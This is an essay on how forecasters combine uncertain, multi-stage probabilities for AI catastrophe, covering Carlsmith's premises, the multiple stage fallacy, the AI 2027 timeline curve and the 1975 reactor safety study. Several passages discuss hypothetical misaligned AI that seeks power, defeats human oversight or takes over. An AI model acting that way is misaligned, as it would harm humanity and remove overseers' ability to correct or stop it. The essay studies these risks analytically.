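Froolow took the simulation method from a paper about extraterrestrial life. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked why we see no sign of other civilisations in a galaxy with so many stars. Researchers usually estimate the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, including the rate at which stars form, the fraction of them with planets and the number of years a civilisation remains detectable. They often enter one best guess for each factor and get a large number, which makes the lack of any sign look like a paradox.

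Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argued that the paradox comes from treating guesses about the factors behind intelligent life as certain. In their simplified example, the probability that intelligent life arises around a given star is the product of nine factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Using the midpoint of 0.1 for all nine gives one chance in a billion per star, or 100 expected civilisations among 100 billion stars. The chance of an empty galaxy would then be about 4 in 10⁴⁴. When they instead drew each factor at random from its range, the galaxy was empty 21 per cent of the time.

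The expected number of civilisations is 100 in both versions, as the rule for means implies, and only the chance of finding none changes. If the expected number is N, the chance of an empty galaxy is roughly e^−N, which is close to 1 when N is tiny and nearly 0 when N is 100. Raising N from 100 to a million barely lowers that chance, so draws with a huge N cannot offset the many draws with N close to zero.

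Sandberg and colleagues found the same effect with realistic inputs. They first repeatedly picked a published estimate for each factor at random and multiplied the estimates together, a procedure Froolow copied. The mean was 53 million civilisations, but 30 per cent of the results were below one. When they used distributions based on their own reading of the science, the mean was 27 million, the median was 0.32, and 52 per cent of the results were below one.

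The AI question involves no such curve. The catastrophe in Carlsmith's argument either happens or does not, so the expected number of catastrophes equals the probability of one. If the risk were equally likely to be 3 or 33 per cent, the probability of catastrophe would be the average, 18 per cent.

Uncertainty about a probability changes the total probability when the same unknown risk applies repeatedly. In the discussion under the essay, Froolow compared AI risk to buying a house in a neighbourhood where a bad electrician wired some of the houses. Each year, a badly wired house has a 50 per cent chance of catching fire, and any other house has a 1 per cent chance. If about 18 per cent of the houses have bad wiring, the buyer's risk in the first year is 10 per cent.

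If every house had a 10 per cent chance of fire each year, the chance that a given house would burn at least once in five years would be 41 per cent. The actual chance is 22 per cent, because the fires are concentrated in a few houses, many of which would burn more than once if rebuilt. A forecaster who multiplies an annual AI risk over several decades should account for this effect. But Froolow's survey question was about the total risk, so the effect cannot explain the 1.6 per cent.

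### Where the 1.6 per cent comes from

The low headline figure came from two separate choices, shuffling the answers between respondents and summarising the products with the geometric mean of odds. Froolow later multiplied each respondent's own six answers, which shows the effect of each choice.

| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each respondent's own answers multiplied | 17.3% | 2.3% |
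| Answers shuffled between respondents | 9.7% | 1.6% |

Respondents who gave high answers at one stage tended to give high answers at others. Shuffling breaks up those combinations, which lowers the arithmetic mean from 17.3 to 9.7 per cent. The arithmetic means for the six stages multiply to 9.74 per cent, almost exactly the mean of the shuffled products, so the second-order uncertainty in the simulation did not lower the mean. The choice of summary statistic has a much larger effect than shuffling.

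Froolow had instead compared the 1.6 per cent with the product of the survey averages, 18.7 per cent, and called that the estimate without uncertainty. But those survey averages were also geometric means of odds, which are higher than arithmetic means when the answers are mostly high. For answers of 50, 99 and 99.99 per cent, the arithmetic mean is 83 per cent and the geometric mean of odds is 99 per cent. Using the geometric mean of odds for each stage before multiplying therefore raises the total, while using it to average the products afterwards lowers it.

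The low figure also depends on a few very low answers. When Froolow dropped the highest and lowest tenth of answers to each question, the geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6 to about 7 per cent.

### Mean, median or geometric mean of odds?

Several commenters on the essay thought Froolow should have used the arithmetic mean. One of them described a game with two coins in which the player wins if both land heads. The first coin is fair. The second lands heads either 2 or 98 per cent of the time, and the player does not know which. The chance of winning is therefore either 1 or 49 per cent, and a player who played with many such pairs of coins would win a quarter of the games. The geometric mean of odds gives only 9 per cent. A player who relied on that figure would turn down a bet that pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss, even though the bet gains $5 on average.

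Supporters of the geometric mean of odds were mostly thinking of a different task, combining forecasts from several people. On 69 geopolitical questions answered by 1,300 forecasters, the geometric mean was more accurate than the arithmetic mean or the median. It also did slightly better on about 850 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Its average squared error there was 0.116, compared with 0.122 for the arithmetic mean and 0.121 for the median, when all three gave more weight to recent forecasts.

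The geometric mean of odds also handles new evidence sensibly. If every forecaster learns the same fact and doubles their odds, the combined odds double too, which is not generally true of the arithmetic mean of probabilities. It also responds to very confident forecasts. If one person says 10 per cent and another says 0.1 per cent, the combined forecast is about 1 per cent. If the second person says 0.01 per cent instead, it falls to about 0.3 per cent, while the arithmetic mean stays at about 5 per cent.

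That responsiveness helps if the second person has inside information and does harm if they are just overconfident. A single forecast of zero reduces the combined figure to zero, whatever the other forecasts are. Suppose an investment returns 500 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, while the alternative is guaranteed to return 10. If there is an even chance that the forecaster who says 10 per cent is right, the investment is worth about 25 on average, however close to zero the other forecast is.

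The arithmetic mean is the right choice for someone who thinks one of a list of possibilities is true but does not know which. The geometric mean of odds is a reasonable default for pooling considered forecasts from people with different information. Froolow expressed a weak preference for the geometric mean as a summary, but said either average was defensible and regarded the distribution as the main point.

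For the simulation, however, the arithmetic mean is easier to justify. Froolow interpreted the 5,000 products as possible worlds, and the probability of catastrophe across possible worlds is their arithmetic mean, 9.7 per cent. If the aim was instead to pool 42 forecasters, there was no reason to shuffle their answers, because one could pool their direct estimates of the overall risk. The geometric mean of odds for those estimates is 23.2 per cent, ten times the 2.3 per cent from multiplying their own stage answers, so the respondents' views about the stages and about the total are not very consistent.

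The median has a narrower use, which is to describe a typical forecaster or a typical draw, and a few careless answers barely affect it. It also suits claims that something is more likely than not, such as Froolow's claim about a risk under 3 per cent. But it doesn't reflect how high the risk is in the upper half of the distribution. In the five-stage example, the median is below 1 per cent, and anyone who planned around it would miss nearly all of the danger.

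### What would it mean to live in a low-risk world?

Froolow wanted funders to stop planning for an average risk. If the risk is probably either very low or very high, they should prepare a strategy for each case and spend more on finding out which case applies. This advice does not depend on the 1.6 per cent figure and can be sound. The house buyer in Froolow's example should pay for an electrician's inspection, which would be pointless if every house had the same 10 per cent risk.

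Whether the advice suits AI depends on what the spread in the simulation represents. Suppose one respondent thinks humanity's fate is as unpredictable as a coin toss. Another thinks alignment is equally likely to be easy, with a 1 per cent risk, or very hard, with a 99 per cent risk. Both would put the risk at 50 per cent, but only the second thinks research could reveal whether alignment is easy or hard. Froolow's survey collected single numbers, so it could not distinguish between them. The spread shows how much the respondents disagreed, but gives little idea of how much uncertainty research could remove.

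If the mean risk is 9.7 per cent and about half the possible worlds have a risk under 3 per cent, the average risk in the other half must be more than 16 per cent. Evidence that ruled out the low-risk worlds would therefore raise the estimate sharply, as Froolow acknowledged.

### Do the stages rise and fall together?

Dependence between stages can change the mean total probability, so evidence of dependence matters more than the width of the distributions. One analysis of the answers of Carlsmith's reviewers found positive correlations for 13 of the 15 pairs formed by the six premises. If each correlation were independently as likely to be positive as negative, at least 13 would be positive only 0.4 per cent of the time.

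That figure overstates the evidence because the 15 correlations are not independent. They come from the same few reviewers, so one unusual reviewer can make several of them positive at once. Thorstad, for example, gave the lowest figures on three of the six premises. The analyst also left out one reviewer, split another's combined estimates evenly across several premises, and admitted that the result might not have appeared in the analysis if it had pointed the other way.

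Froolow's larger survey supports the same conclusion, since shuffling the answers nearly halved the mean. Froolow found that answers to different questions were more correlated than would be expected by chance, though most of the correlation involved the question about alignment.

People's answers about different stages could be correlated even if the stages themselves were independent, because some people may be gloomier than others or readier to give high numbers. Conversely, if all reviewers agreed on every stage's probability, there would be no correlation to measure, but a common cause could still link the stages. Very rapid progress in AI, for instance, could leave less time to solve alignment and also make it harder to stop a system that was seeking power.

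Some links between stages would lower the total probability. If alignment is visibly difficult, companies may be more careful about what they deploy. Carlsmith expected smaller accidents to serve as warnings, so more early failures might leave the world better prepared to prevent a takeover. Neither the reviewers' answers nor the survey can show whether these links are stronger than the ones that raise the risk.

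Carlsmith's method can take account of dependence without a covariance term, because each of his probabilities is conditional on the earlier premises being true. In the five-stage example with stages that rise and fall together, the first stage has a 50 per cent chance. If it happens, that is strong evidence that every stage has a probability of 0.9, so the probability of the second stage rises to 82 per cent. The next three rise to 89, 90 and 90 per cent, and the five multiply to the correct total of 29.5 per cent. A forecaster who used 50 per cent for every stage would multiply correctly but get 3.1 per cent, because they had not updated the later probabilities on the earlier stages happening.

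These adjustments are hard to make in full. A sceptic who thinks the second premise unlikely has to imagine being wrong about it, work out what else that mistake would imply, and then judge the third. Anyone who adjusts their estimates too little at each step will underestimate the total probability of a chain whose stages are positively correlated.

*What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) gives an example in which the dependence comes from the stages themselves. It uses a model by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne in which four layers protect humanity. Technical limits or a ban may stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. If both fail, powerful AI may be aligned. If it is not, people may still detect and disable dangerous systems, which the model calls oversight. If each layer has a 50 per cent chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed, the chance that all four fail is 6.25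 per cent.

But people may need AI to oversee AI, and oversight that relies on AI would fail if that AI were misaligned. Grossi supposes that half of the chance of successful oversight comes from such methods. If alignment fails, the chance that oversight works then falls from 50 to 25 per cent, and the chance that all four layers fail rises to 9.4 per cent. If a third of the chance of successful oversight depends on alignment and another third on a ban, the chance that all four fail is 10.4 per cent.

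These increases apply only if the original 50 per cent for oversight did not already allow for the failure of alignment. The model requires a probability that does, so a careful forecaster would have started with a lower chance of successful oversight. Grossi is right that someone who assigns 50 per cent to every layer out of ignorance could easily overlook this.

A failed layer can also weaken a later one less directly. Grossi describes a case in which an alarming accident leads governments to restrict AI research, funding dries up, and a powerful system emerges anyway, mostly by improving itself. The attempted ban would then have left the methods for controlling such a system out of date. To estimate the chance that oversight would work, a forecaster would need to know whether anyone had tried to impose a ban, not just that no ban had stopped the system.

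## Does the way the chain is drawn change the answer?

Carlsmith split his argument into six stages, but he could have used three or twenty, or listed the ways humanity might survive. A forecaster who got every conditional probability right would reach the same overall probability with any of these methods, because the event is the same. Real forecasters often get different answers, and people have long argued about whether splitting an event into stages makes it look less likely than it is.

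### The multiple stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump had to get through and gave each a probability of 50 per cent, which multiplies to 1.6 per cent. By March 2016 Trump had passed the first four. Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the last two, collecting enough delegates and winning the party convention. Prediction markets put his chance at 74 per cent, and he won the nomination.

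Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used this forecast to illustrate what he calls the multiple stage fallacy. Someone lists the stages leading to an outcome, gives each a probability, multiplies them and gets a small number. He thinks this method usually goes wrong in three ways.

The most important problem is poor conditioning. A forecaster judging Trump's chances at the convention should picture him having already won everything before it, but Silver was probably picturing the Trump of August 2015. Yudkowsky argues that knowing this rule is not enough, because people change their minds less when they imagine a surprise than when they live through one.

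Forecasters also forget that there may be other ways to reach the outcome, so some of the listed stages may be optional, and they avoid extreme probabilities. To match the markets in March 2016, a forecaster had to give Trump about 90 per cent on delegates and 80 per cent at the convention, which would have sounded overconfident to anyone who had not seen the market price. If nobody is willing to go that high, a long enough list of stages will make any outcome look improbable, and a motivated sceptic can always add more stages.

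Silver's last two stages explain only part of his low figure. Replacing their combined 25 per cent with the markets' 74 per cent raises the total from 1.6 to 4.6 per cent. The first four stages account for the rest, and a single surprising nomination cannot show that those probabilities were wrong. Yudkowsky allowed that a low estimate in 2015 might not have been crazy.

### Is it really a fallacy?

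Multiplying the stages' probabilities is valid as long as each one is conditional on the earlier stages. An estimate made this way is therefore wrong only if someone has misjudged a probability or treated an optional stage as necessary. Several commenters on Yudkowsky's post disliked the word "fallacy" for this reason, because they thought it let a critic dismiss an estimate without finding the mistake in it. One recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, used the method all the time.

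Yudkowsky's most scornful example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them later, would work. Kaufman replied that all his probabilities were already conditional, and that he had left out other routes because he thought them much less likely. An anonymous commenter still found a plausible weakness. Kaufman's figures implied about a 3 per cent chance that a person would be properly frozen and stay frozen. If that happened, one likely reason would be that cryonics had become large and successful, and in that world somebody would also be more likely to develop revival technology. Kaufman had about 30 probabilities, and it is hard to adjust each one for every connection of this kind.

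Carlsmith took the worry seriously but pointed out that leaving a claim unsplit can hide how many conditions it depends on. His three-premise version was partly a test of this, and it gave nearly the same total as the six-premise one. This is only mild evidence that the number of stages had little effect on his answer, because he knew the first total when he chose the second set of numbers. He also doubted that scenarios outside his premises made up more than about half of the risk. If he is right, including them would at most roughly double his figure.

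The argument resumed after Yudkowsky and Soares published their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One reviewer of the book put the chance of extinction or permanent loss of control from misaligned AI at 2.6 per cent, using five stages:

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.026.

The factors are the chances that people build superintelligent agents, that ordinary training fails to align them, that better methods fail too, that nobody shuts the systems down after a near miss, and that the systems can take over. The reviewer knew about the multiple stage fallacy but said the estimate avoided it, because each figure assumed that the earlier safeguards had failed.

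Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied that saying this does not protect against the error. He also objected to the reviewer's appeal to general uncertainty about each step, and showed that the same reasoning can produce high estimates of risk. Suppose humanity has to survive superintelligent AI in 2026, then in 2027, and so on for a hundred years. A forecaster who knows nothing in particular about 2093 might give humanity a 99 per cent chance of surviving that year, and the same chance for every other year. The chance of catastrophe over the hundred years is then 63 per cent.

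The reviewer's second and third safeguards look especially likely to fail together. If ordinary training does not align an AI, the problem is probably harder than the reviewer expected, so the better methods are more likely to fail too. A forecaster who raised those methods' chance of failure from 30 to 60 per cent for that reason, and the chance of no shutdown from 40 to 60 per cent, would get 7.8 per cent, three times the original total. These adjustments are invented but not extreme.

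### Naming the parts

Psychologists have found that people can judge an event more likely when it is divided into parts. In a study reported in 1994, Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked Stanford students about causes of death in the United States. Students who judged "natural causes" as a whole gave an average of 58 per cent. Others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, which Tversky and Koehler called unpacking, and their averages added up to 73 per cent. A general description covers many possibilities that people do not think of, and naming a few brings them to mind.

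People also give too little weight to whatever a list leaves out. In a 1978 experiment by Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues, participants estimated how often various faults would stop a car from starting. When the researchers removed several faults from the list, participants raised their estimate for "all other problems" by much less than the share those faults had accounted for.

The parts in these experiments were alternative ways for something to happen, but Yudkowsky's complaint is about parts that must all happen, where a longer list lowers the overall estimate. The evidence for that effect in forecasts of AI catastrophe is mixed, since the product of the superforecasters' probabilities was higher than their direct estimate in 2022 and lower in 2023.

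### Ways to fail and ways to survive

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a wiki entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes two kinds of model. In a conjunctive model, disaster requires several conditions to all hold, so it cannot be more likely than the least likely one. In a disjunctive model, any one condition is enough, so disaster is at least as likely as the most likely condition. Carlsmith's model is conjunctive.

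Nate Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, lists the steps needed for survival rather than ruin. He thinks ruin is the default, with a probability of over 90 per cent within our lifetimes, because so many things have to go right for humanity to survive. He puts them in three groups. The state of the world must allow someone to use AI to make things safe, which includes giving a leading developer enough time. Researchers must solve the technical alignment problem and see every lethal difficulty early enough to deal with it. The organisation that builds AGI first must be run well enough to tell real solutions from fake ones and to keep its technology from leaking.

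*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, lists the four layers of protection that Grossi criticised (technical limits, a ban, alignment and oversight). Catastrophe requires all four to fail, so the model is conjunctive, like Carlsmith's, although it lists ways to survive instead of dangers.

Suppose a forecaster has no idea about any item on these lists and gives each one a 50 per cent chance, assuming the earlier items have gone the way the calculation requires.

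| How the question is divided | Calculation | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's six premises, all needed for catastrophe | 0.5⁶ | 1.6% |
| Cappelen and colleagues' four layers, all of which must fail | 0.5⁴ | 6.25% |
| Carlsmith's three premises, all needed for catastrophe | 0.5³ | 12.5% |
| Cappelen and colleagues' two premises, both needed for catastrophe | 0.5² | 25% |
| Soares's three headings, all needed for survival | 1 − 0.5³ | 87.5% |

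Some of these differences are legitimate because the questions differ. Carlsmith's deadline is 2070, whereas Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years. But the 6.25 and 25 per cent both come from *AI Survival Stories* and describe the same outcome. The paper begins with a two-premise argument, that AI will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity, and then splits the ways each premise could fail into two. A forecaster who gives technical limits and a ban 50 per cent each has implied a 75 per cent chance that AI never becomes extremely powerful, but would have said 50 per cent if asked about the first premise directly.

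An answer of 50 per cent therefore favours whichever side has more alternatives listed. Someone who believed the total was 6.25 per cent would have to give Carlsmith's six premises about 63 per cent each, and Soares's three headings about 98 per cent each. A person reluctant to go above 90 per cent could express that belief in Carlsmith's structure but not in Soares's.

### Can the pessimist's list be too long as well?

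Soares had warned people about multiplying many stages, and he expected readers to accuse him of doing the same to the chance of survival. He agreed that his conditions are correlated, since a world able to solve one of these problems is more likely to be able to solve the others. Survival is therefore more likely than the product of their individual probabilities. He wrote that adding problems to the list cannot push his estimate of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence.

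Suppose survival requires solving ten problems. There is a 10 per cent chance that humanity is competent and solves each with a probability of 95 per cent, and a 90 per cent chance that it is not and solves each with a probability of 50 per cent. The chance of solving all ten is then about 6 per cent, nearly all of it from the case in which humanity is competent. The average chance of solving any one problem is 54.5 per cent, and a forecaster who used that average for all ten and multiplied them together would get 0.2 per cent. Extra problems make little difference once the list is long, because the estimate depends mostly on the 10 per cent chance that humanity is competent.

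In Soares's case, the long list matters less than his low opinion of how institutions perform. His main evidence is the American government's response to Covid-19, which included a ban on private testing. This is relevant, but it is weak support for a figure above 90 per cent, since governments have handled some other dangers better.

His model also leaves out the stage in which an early rogue AI defeats humanity. In a comment under the essay, the blogger titotal objected that Soares treats this defeat as nearly certain without even stating this as a premise. Rob Bensinger, who had helped to edit the essay, answered that human intelligence is weak in ways that a machine could easily surpass. Bensinger may be right, but that is an argument for giving this stage a high probability, and readers can't judge that probability if the model doesn't list the stage.

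### How far apart can reasonable lists take people?

Cappelen and colleagues tried several sets of numbers on their four layers. A strong optimist who gives each layer a 90 per cent chance of working gets a 0.01 per cent risk of destruction, while a pessimist who gives each 10 per cent gets 66 per cent. The pessimist's risk is 6,561 times the optimist's. They mistakenly present this as the ratio between the two chances of survival, which are 99.99 and 34 per cent and differ by a factor of about three. They also make a smaller error for a hesitant pessimist, who gives each layer between 5 and 25 per cent. They put the risk at roughly 24 to 81 per cent, but the lower figure should be 32 per cent, which is the risk when all four layers are at 25 per cent.

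Cappelen and colleagues present their focus on survival as a way to shift the burden of proof. Sceptics usually attack stories of destruction as speculative. Cappelen and colleagues want them to explain how humanity would survive and to notice that survival stories are speculative too. They add that anyone who gives AI at most an 80 per cent chance of never becoming extremely powerful must be at least 75 per cent confident in alignment or oversight to keep the risk of destruction below 5 per cent.

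The arithmetic is right, and it is a useful check on people who have never said why they feel safe, but it does not settle which side has the burden of proof. A sceptic could equally point out that getting a risk above 5 per cent from Carlsmith's six premises requires giving them an average probability of more than 60 per cent. The case for a high risk has to come from the paper's objections to each layer. These include the objections that no country wants to stop developing AI alone and that safety measures would have to keep working for thousands of years as the systems grew stronger.

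### What a missing item does

Carlsmith's estimate of the risk is too low if he missed a route to catastrophe, while Cappelen and colleagues' estimate is too high if they missed a route to survival. The philosopher Leonard Dung made the point about survival in a commentary, and suggested treating models that list routes to survival as an upper bound on the risk and more direct models as a lower bound. These are bounds only if the probabilities for the listed items are right, which is a large assumption for both.

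Dung's example of a missing route is a world with many superhuman AIs, in which the aligned ones hold the others in check. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accepted it as a fifth survival story. They agreed that their estimate is in principle an upper bound, but doubted that it is far too high. They compared their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons for staying away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter, since the real reason is rarely something else. This comparison is too favourable to the model, because most people have experience of friends missing parties but none of a civilisation surviving the arrival of extremely powerful AI.

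*AI Survival Stories* itself suggests an obvious repair, which is to add a layer for "other survival stories". Grossi doubts that anyone can estimate that layer's chance of working. If every layer has a 50 per cent chance, adding this one halves the risk from 6.25 to 3.1 per cent. If the new layer instead contains four separate stories, each with a 50 per cent chance, the risk falls to 0.39 per cent. The two figures differ only in how many unknown stories they assume. Grossi concludes that the total risk can only be stated given some assumption about those stories.

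That goes a little too far, since a forecaster can still check how often similar lists in other fields have proved incomplete and choose a rough figure for what this one omits. Fischhoff's car experiment is a reason to choose a larger figure than feels natural. The choice deserves as much attention as any named layer. Carlsmith's chain needs a similar allowance for unknown routes to catastrophe.

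### A race instead of a chain

Multiplying probabilities along a chain ignores when each event happens. Froolow, whose simulation of uncertain stages appears in the previous section, argued in a second essay that timing matters because an AI catastrophe can happen only if nothing else prevents it first. For example, researchers might solve alignment so thoroughly that the danger disappears, or a nuclear war might end AI development.

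Froolow turned Carlsmith's chain into a race between an AI catastrophe and a solution to alignment, using a 2022 survey of people interested in AI risk. The median respondent expected a catastrophe, if one came, between 2054 and 2057, and a solution in 2060. In a model that used only the medians, the solution would always arrive a few years too late. But about a fifth of respondents expected the solution first.

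The simulation ran the race thousands of times with dates drawn at random from the answers. Froolow held the probability of each stage at its average so that any change in the result would come from the timing. The risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8 to 6.7 per cent. Moving the arrival date of AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk.

Adding a missing process changed the answer without anyone revising the original inputs, as it did when climate modellers added oceans to their nuclear winter models in the 1980s. Froolow did not call the new model better than Carlsmith's. It includes timing, but it also treats alignment as a single event that removes all danger, which Carlsmith did not need to assume. Some of the probability taken from AI catastrophe also moved to other disasters, so the total risk to humanity fell by less than the AI figures suggest.

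The model may also count the chance of solving alignment twice. Froolow meant the alignment stage in the chain to cover only the chance that alignment turns out to be trivially easy, and the race to cover the chance that it is hard but gets solved. But Froolow admitted that some survey questions were ambiguous. A respondent who thought that decades of research would probably succeed may have already lowered their answer at the alignment stage, and the race would then lower the risk again for the same reason.

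### The curve behind "AI 2027"

Any model with dates in it needs a forecast of when advanced AI will arrive. The best-known recent forecast accompanied "AI 2027", a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The computational physicist titotal (2025) reviewed the forecast's code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* and objected more to the shape of the curve the group had assumed than to the numbers it had put in.

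One of the group's two methods started from measurements by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates a system's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The forecasting model began with a horizon of 15 minutes at 80 per cent reliability and an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, then calculated when the horizon would be long enough for a "superhuman coder". Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, set that threshold at a horizon of ten years.

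The forecasters gave about 40 per cent probability to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long, and about the same to a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. On the second curve the doublings take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then 3.65, and so on. The time needed for n doublings is

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 months,

which never exceeds 45 months, however large n is. The horizon becomes infinite before the end of 2029, wherever it starts.

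The table gives the time to reach a ten-year horizon from two starting points, counting a year as 2,000 working hours. It leaves out the full model's further speed-up for AI's help with research.

| Starting horizon | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 234 months | 45 months |

Making the first AI 60 billion times less capable delays the superhuman coder by more than 13 years on one curve and by 8 months on the other. When a Reddit user made the same change in the group's simulation, which mixes both curves, the median arrival moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still mid-2026.

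As titotal acknowledged, a curve that reaches infinity might still be a good approximation for a few years. But it needs strong support, and the support was weak. The group argued that going from one-month to two-month tasks requires fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks. It also cited METR's finding that the doubling time was 3.5 months in 2024–2025, compared with 7 months over 2019–2025. Neither point supports this particular curve over the many others that also speed up. The 10 per cent figure had no stated source, and the original simulation never varied it.

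The forecasters thanked titotal with a $500 bounty. They withdrew one argument for the curve, about the shrinking delay between training a model and releasing it, after titotal showed that it supported the opposite conclusion. They conceded that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary, but found titotal's alternative less plausible. They also thought it better to model important processes by judgement than to leave them out for lack of data. They said that without the superexponential curve, superhuman coders by the end of 2027 would be much less likely, but the chance would still be more than 10 per cent. An updated version of the model had medians of 2029 and 2030.

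Other readers disagreed about how closely a forecast must be tied to past data. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* found titotal too strict in several places. *The practical value of flawed models* defended using imperfect forecasts, although its author had also distrusted the superexponential curve and had set the curve's probability to about zero when trying out the code.

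### What happened to the forecast in 2026

The group replaced the timelines model with a new one at the end of 2025 and has updated it regularly. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measured progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to 75 per cent. Even so, forecasts were moving earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers, moved from late 2029 to the middle of 2028.

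The shape of the curve remained a problem. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in August that people disagree strongly about superexponential growth, and that this disagreement can produce "vastly different predictions". They were also unsure which time horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite one would. They therefore added two other ways to set the target: how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies, and those companies' revenue. This is a sensible response to structural uncertainty because the new measures do not depend on the disputed curve.

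Less than three months later, the group shortened its forecast sharply. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have been surprising, and that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone had multiplied the pace of progress by 1.7. All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define a superhuman AI researcher as AI that a company would choose, with no human researchers, over a team of the world's best researchers without AI.

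The new forecast is close to the date in the original scenario, but this gives little support to the 2025 curve, because the forecast relies mainly on an estimate of how much AI is speeding up research now, which nobody had in 2025. The form of the model still affects the result. The group's simple extrapolations put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Its full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7-fold acceleration, has a median of February 2027, partly because it lets automation speed up progress further.

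In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast put the probability of an acceleration that large by November below 4 per cent. That forecast already included distributions for the model's parameters. Such an outcome could have happened by chance, but Lifland and colleagues took the miss as a sign that the model was wrong. They have not yet decided whether to change its parameters or its structure.

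## How should a multi-stage estimate and its uncertainty be reported?

The AI Futures Project's miss has a precedent in nuclear engineering. In the 1970s, an argument about a published range that was too narrow changed how engineers report risk.

### The Reactor Safety Study

In October 1975 the NRC published the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), led by the MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen. The study estimated how often the core of a commercial reactor would melt, which had never happened in a commercial plant. It used event trees and fault trees to combine estimates of how often valves, pumps and operators fail, and arrived at about one melt in 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), with an uncertainty of a factor of 5 either way. In its press release, the NRC put the yearly chance that someone living near a plant would die in a reactor accident at one in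 five billion.

After Congressman Morris Udall expressed misgivings about the study, the NRC appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis, including past critics and defenders of the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but they believed its error bounds were "greatly understated". Lewis said in a television interview, The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, that he thought Rasmussen agreed.

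The reviewers found several reasons for the narrow range. Rasmussen's team had derived some distributions from only a few data points. It had studied two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others without widening the range. It had also dropped some errors partway through the chain, so the final figure did not include them.

In the worst example, the team estimated the probability that three neighbouring control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction, would all fail. If rods fail independently, with a probability of one in 10,000 each, the answer is one in a trillion. If one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables all the rods, the answer is one in a million. The team took the geometric mean of the two, one in a billion. The ordinary mean is about one in two million, 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind".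 They thought the team should have published bounds instead of a single number and carried them through the rest of the calculation.

Some readers also mistook the study's medians for means, and so underestimated how many failures it predicted. Anyone who kept the study's median but accepted that its range was too narrow had to raise the mean risk. In a lognormal distribution, widening the range from a factor of 5 to a factor of 20 around the same median more than triples the mean.

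The nuclear industry was less critical. An industry report, cited in the 1981 *Nuclear Technology* paper *WASH-1400*, conceded only that the bounds were perhaps understated, though not necessarily by much. But Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which covered both the industry's reviews and Lewis's, found that the Rasmussen study's error bars were most likely too small by a factor of 13. It also found that the study's mean was 12 times too high. People who thought reactors were safer than the study claimed could therefore still agree with Lewis that its range was too narrow.

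### What changed in nuclear risk assessment

In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable. It told its staff to send the Lewis review to every known recipient of the study (Chilk 1979, *Staff Actions Regarding Risk Assessment Review Group Report*). But it also supported wider use of the method, as Lewis's group had recommended.

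Ten weeks later, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, operators misread what was happening, and part of the reactor core melted. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and human error as important contributors to the risk, and this analysis proved more useful than the team's estimate of how often accidents happen. Six months before the accident, Lewis's group had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect these findings. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* credits the Rasmussen team's foresight with restoring the study's reputation.

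The NRC's next major study, NUREG-1150, covered five plants and used a formal procedure to collect and document expert judgements. According to *Use of expert judgment in NUREG--1150*, its designers developed the procedure in response to criticism from Lewis's group and a later committee, and it allowed the comprehensive uncertainty analysis that the 1975 study had lacked. The NRC still relies on experts where data are sparse, and *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (Xing and Morrow, 2024) sets out how its staff should consult them.

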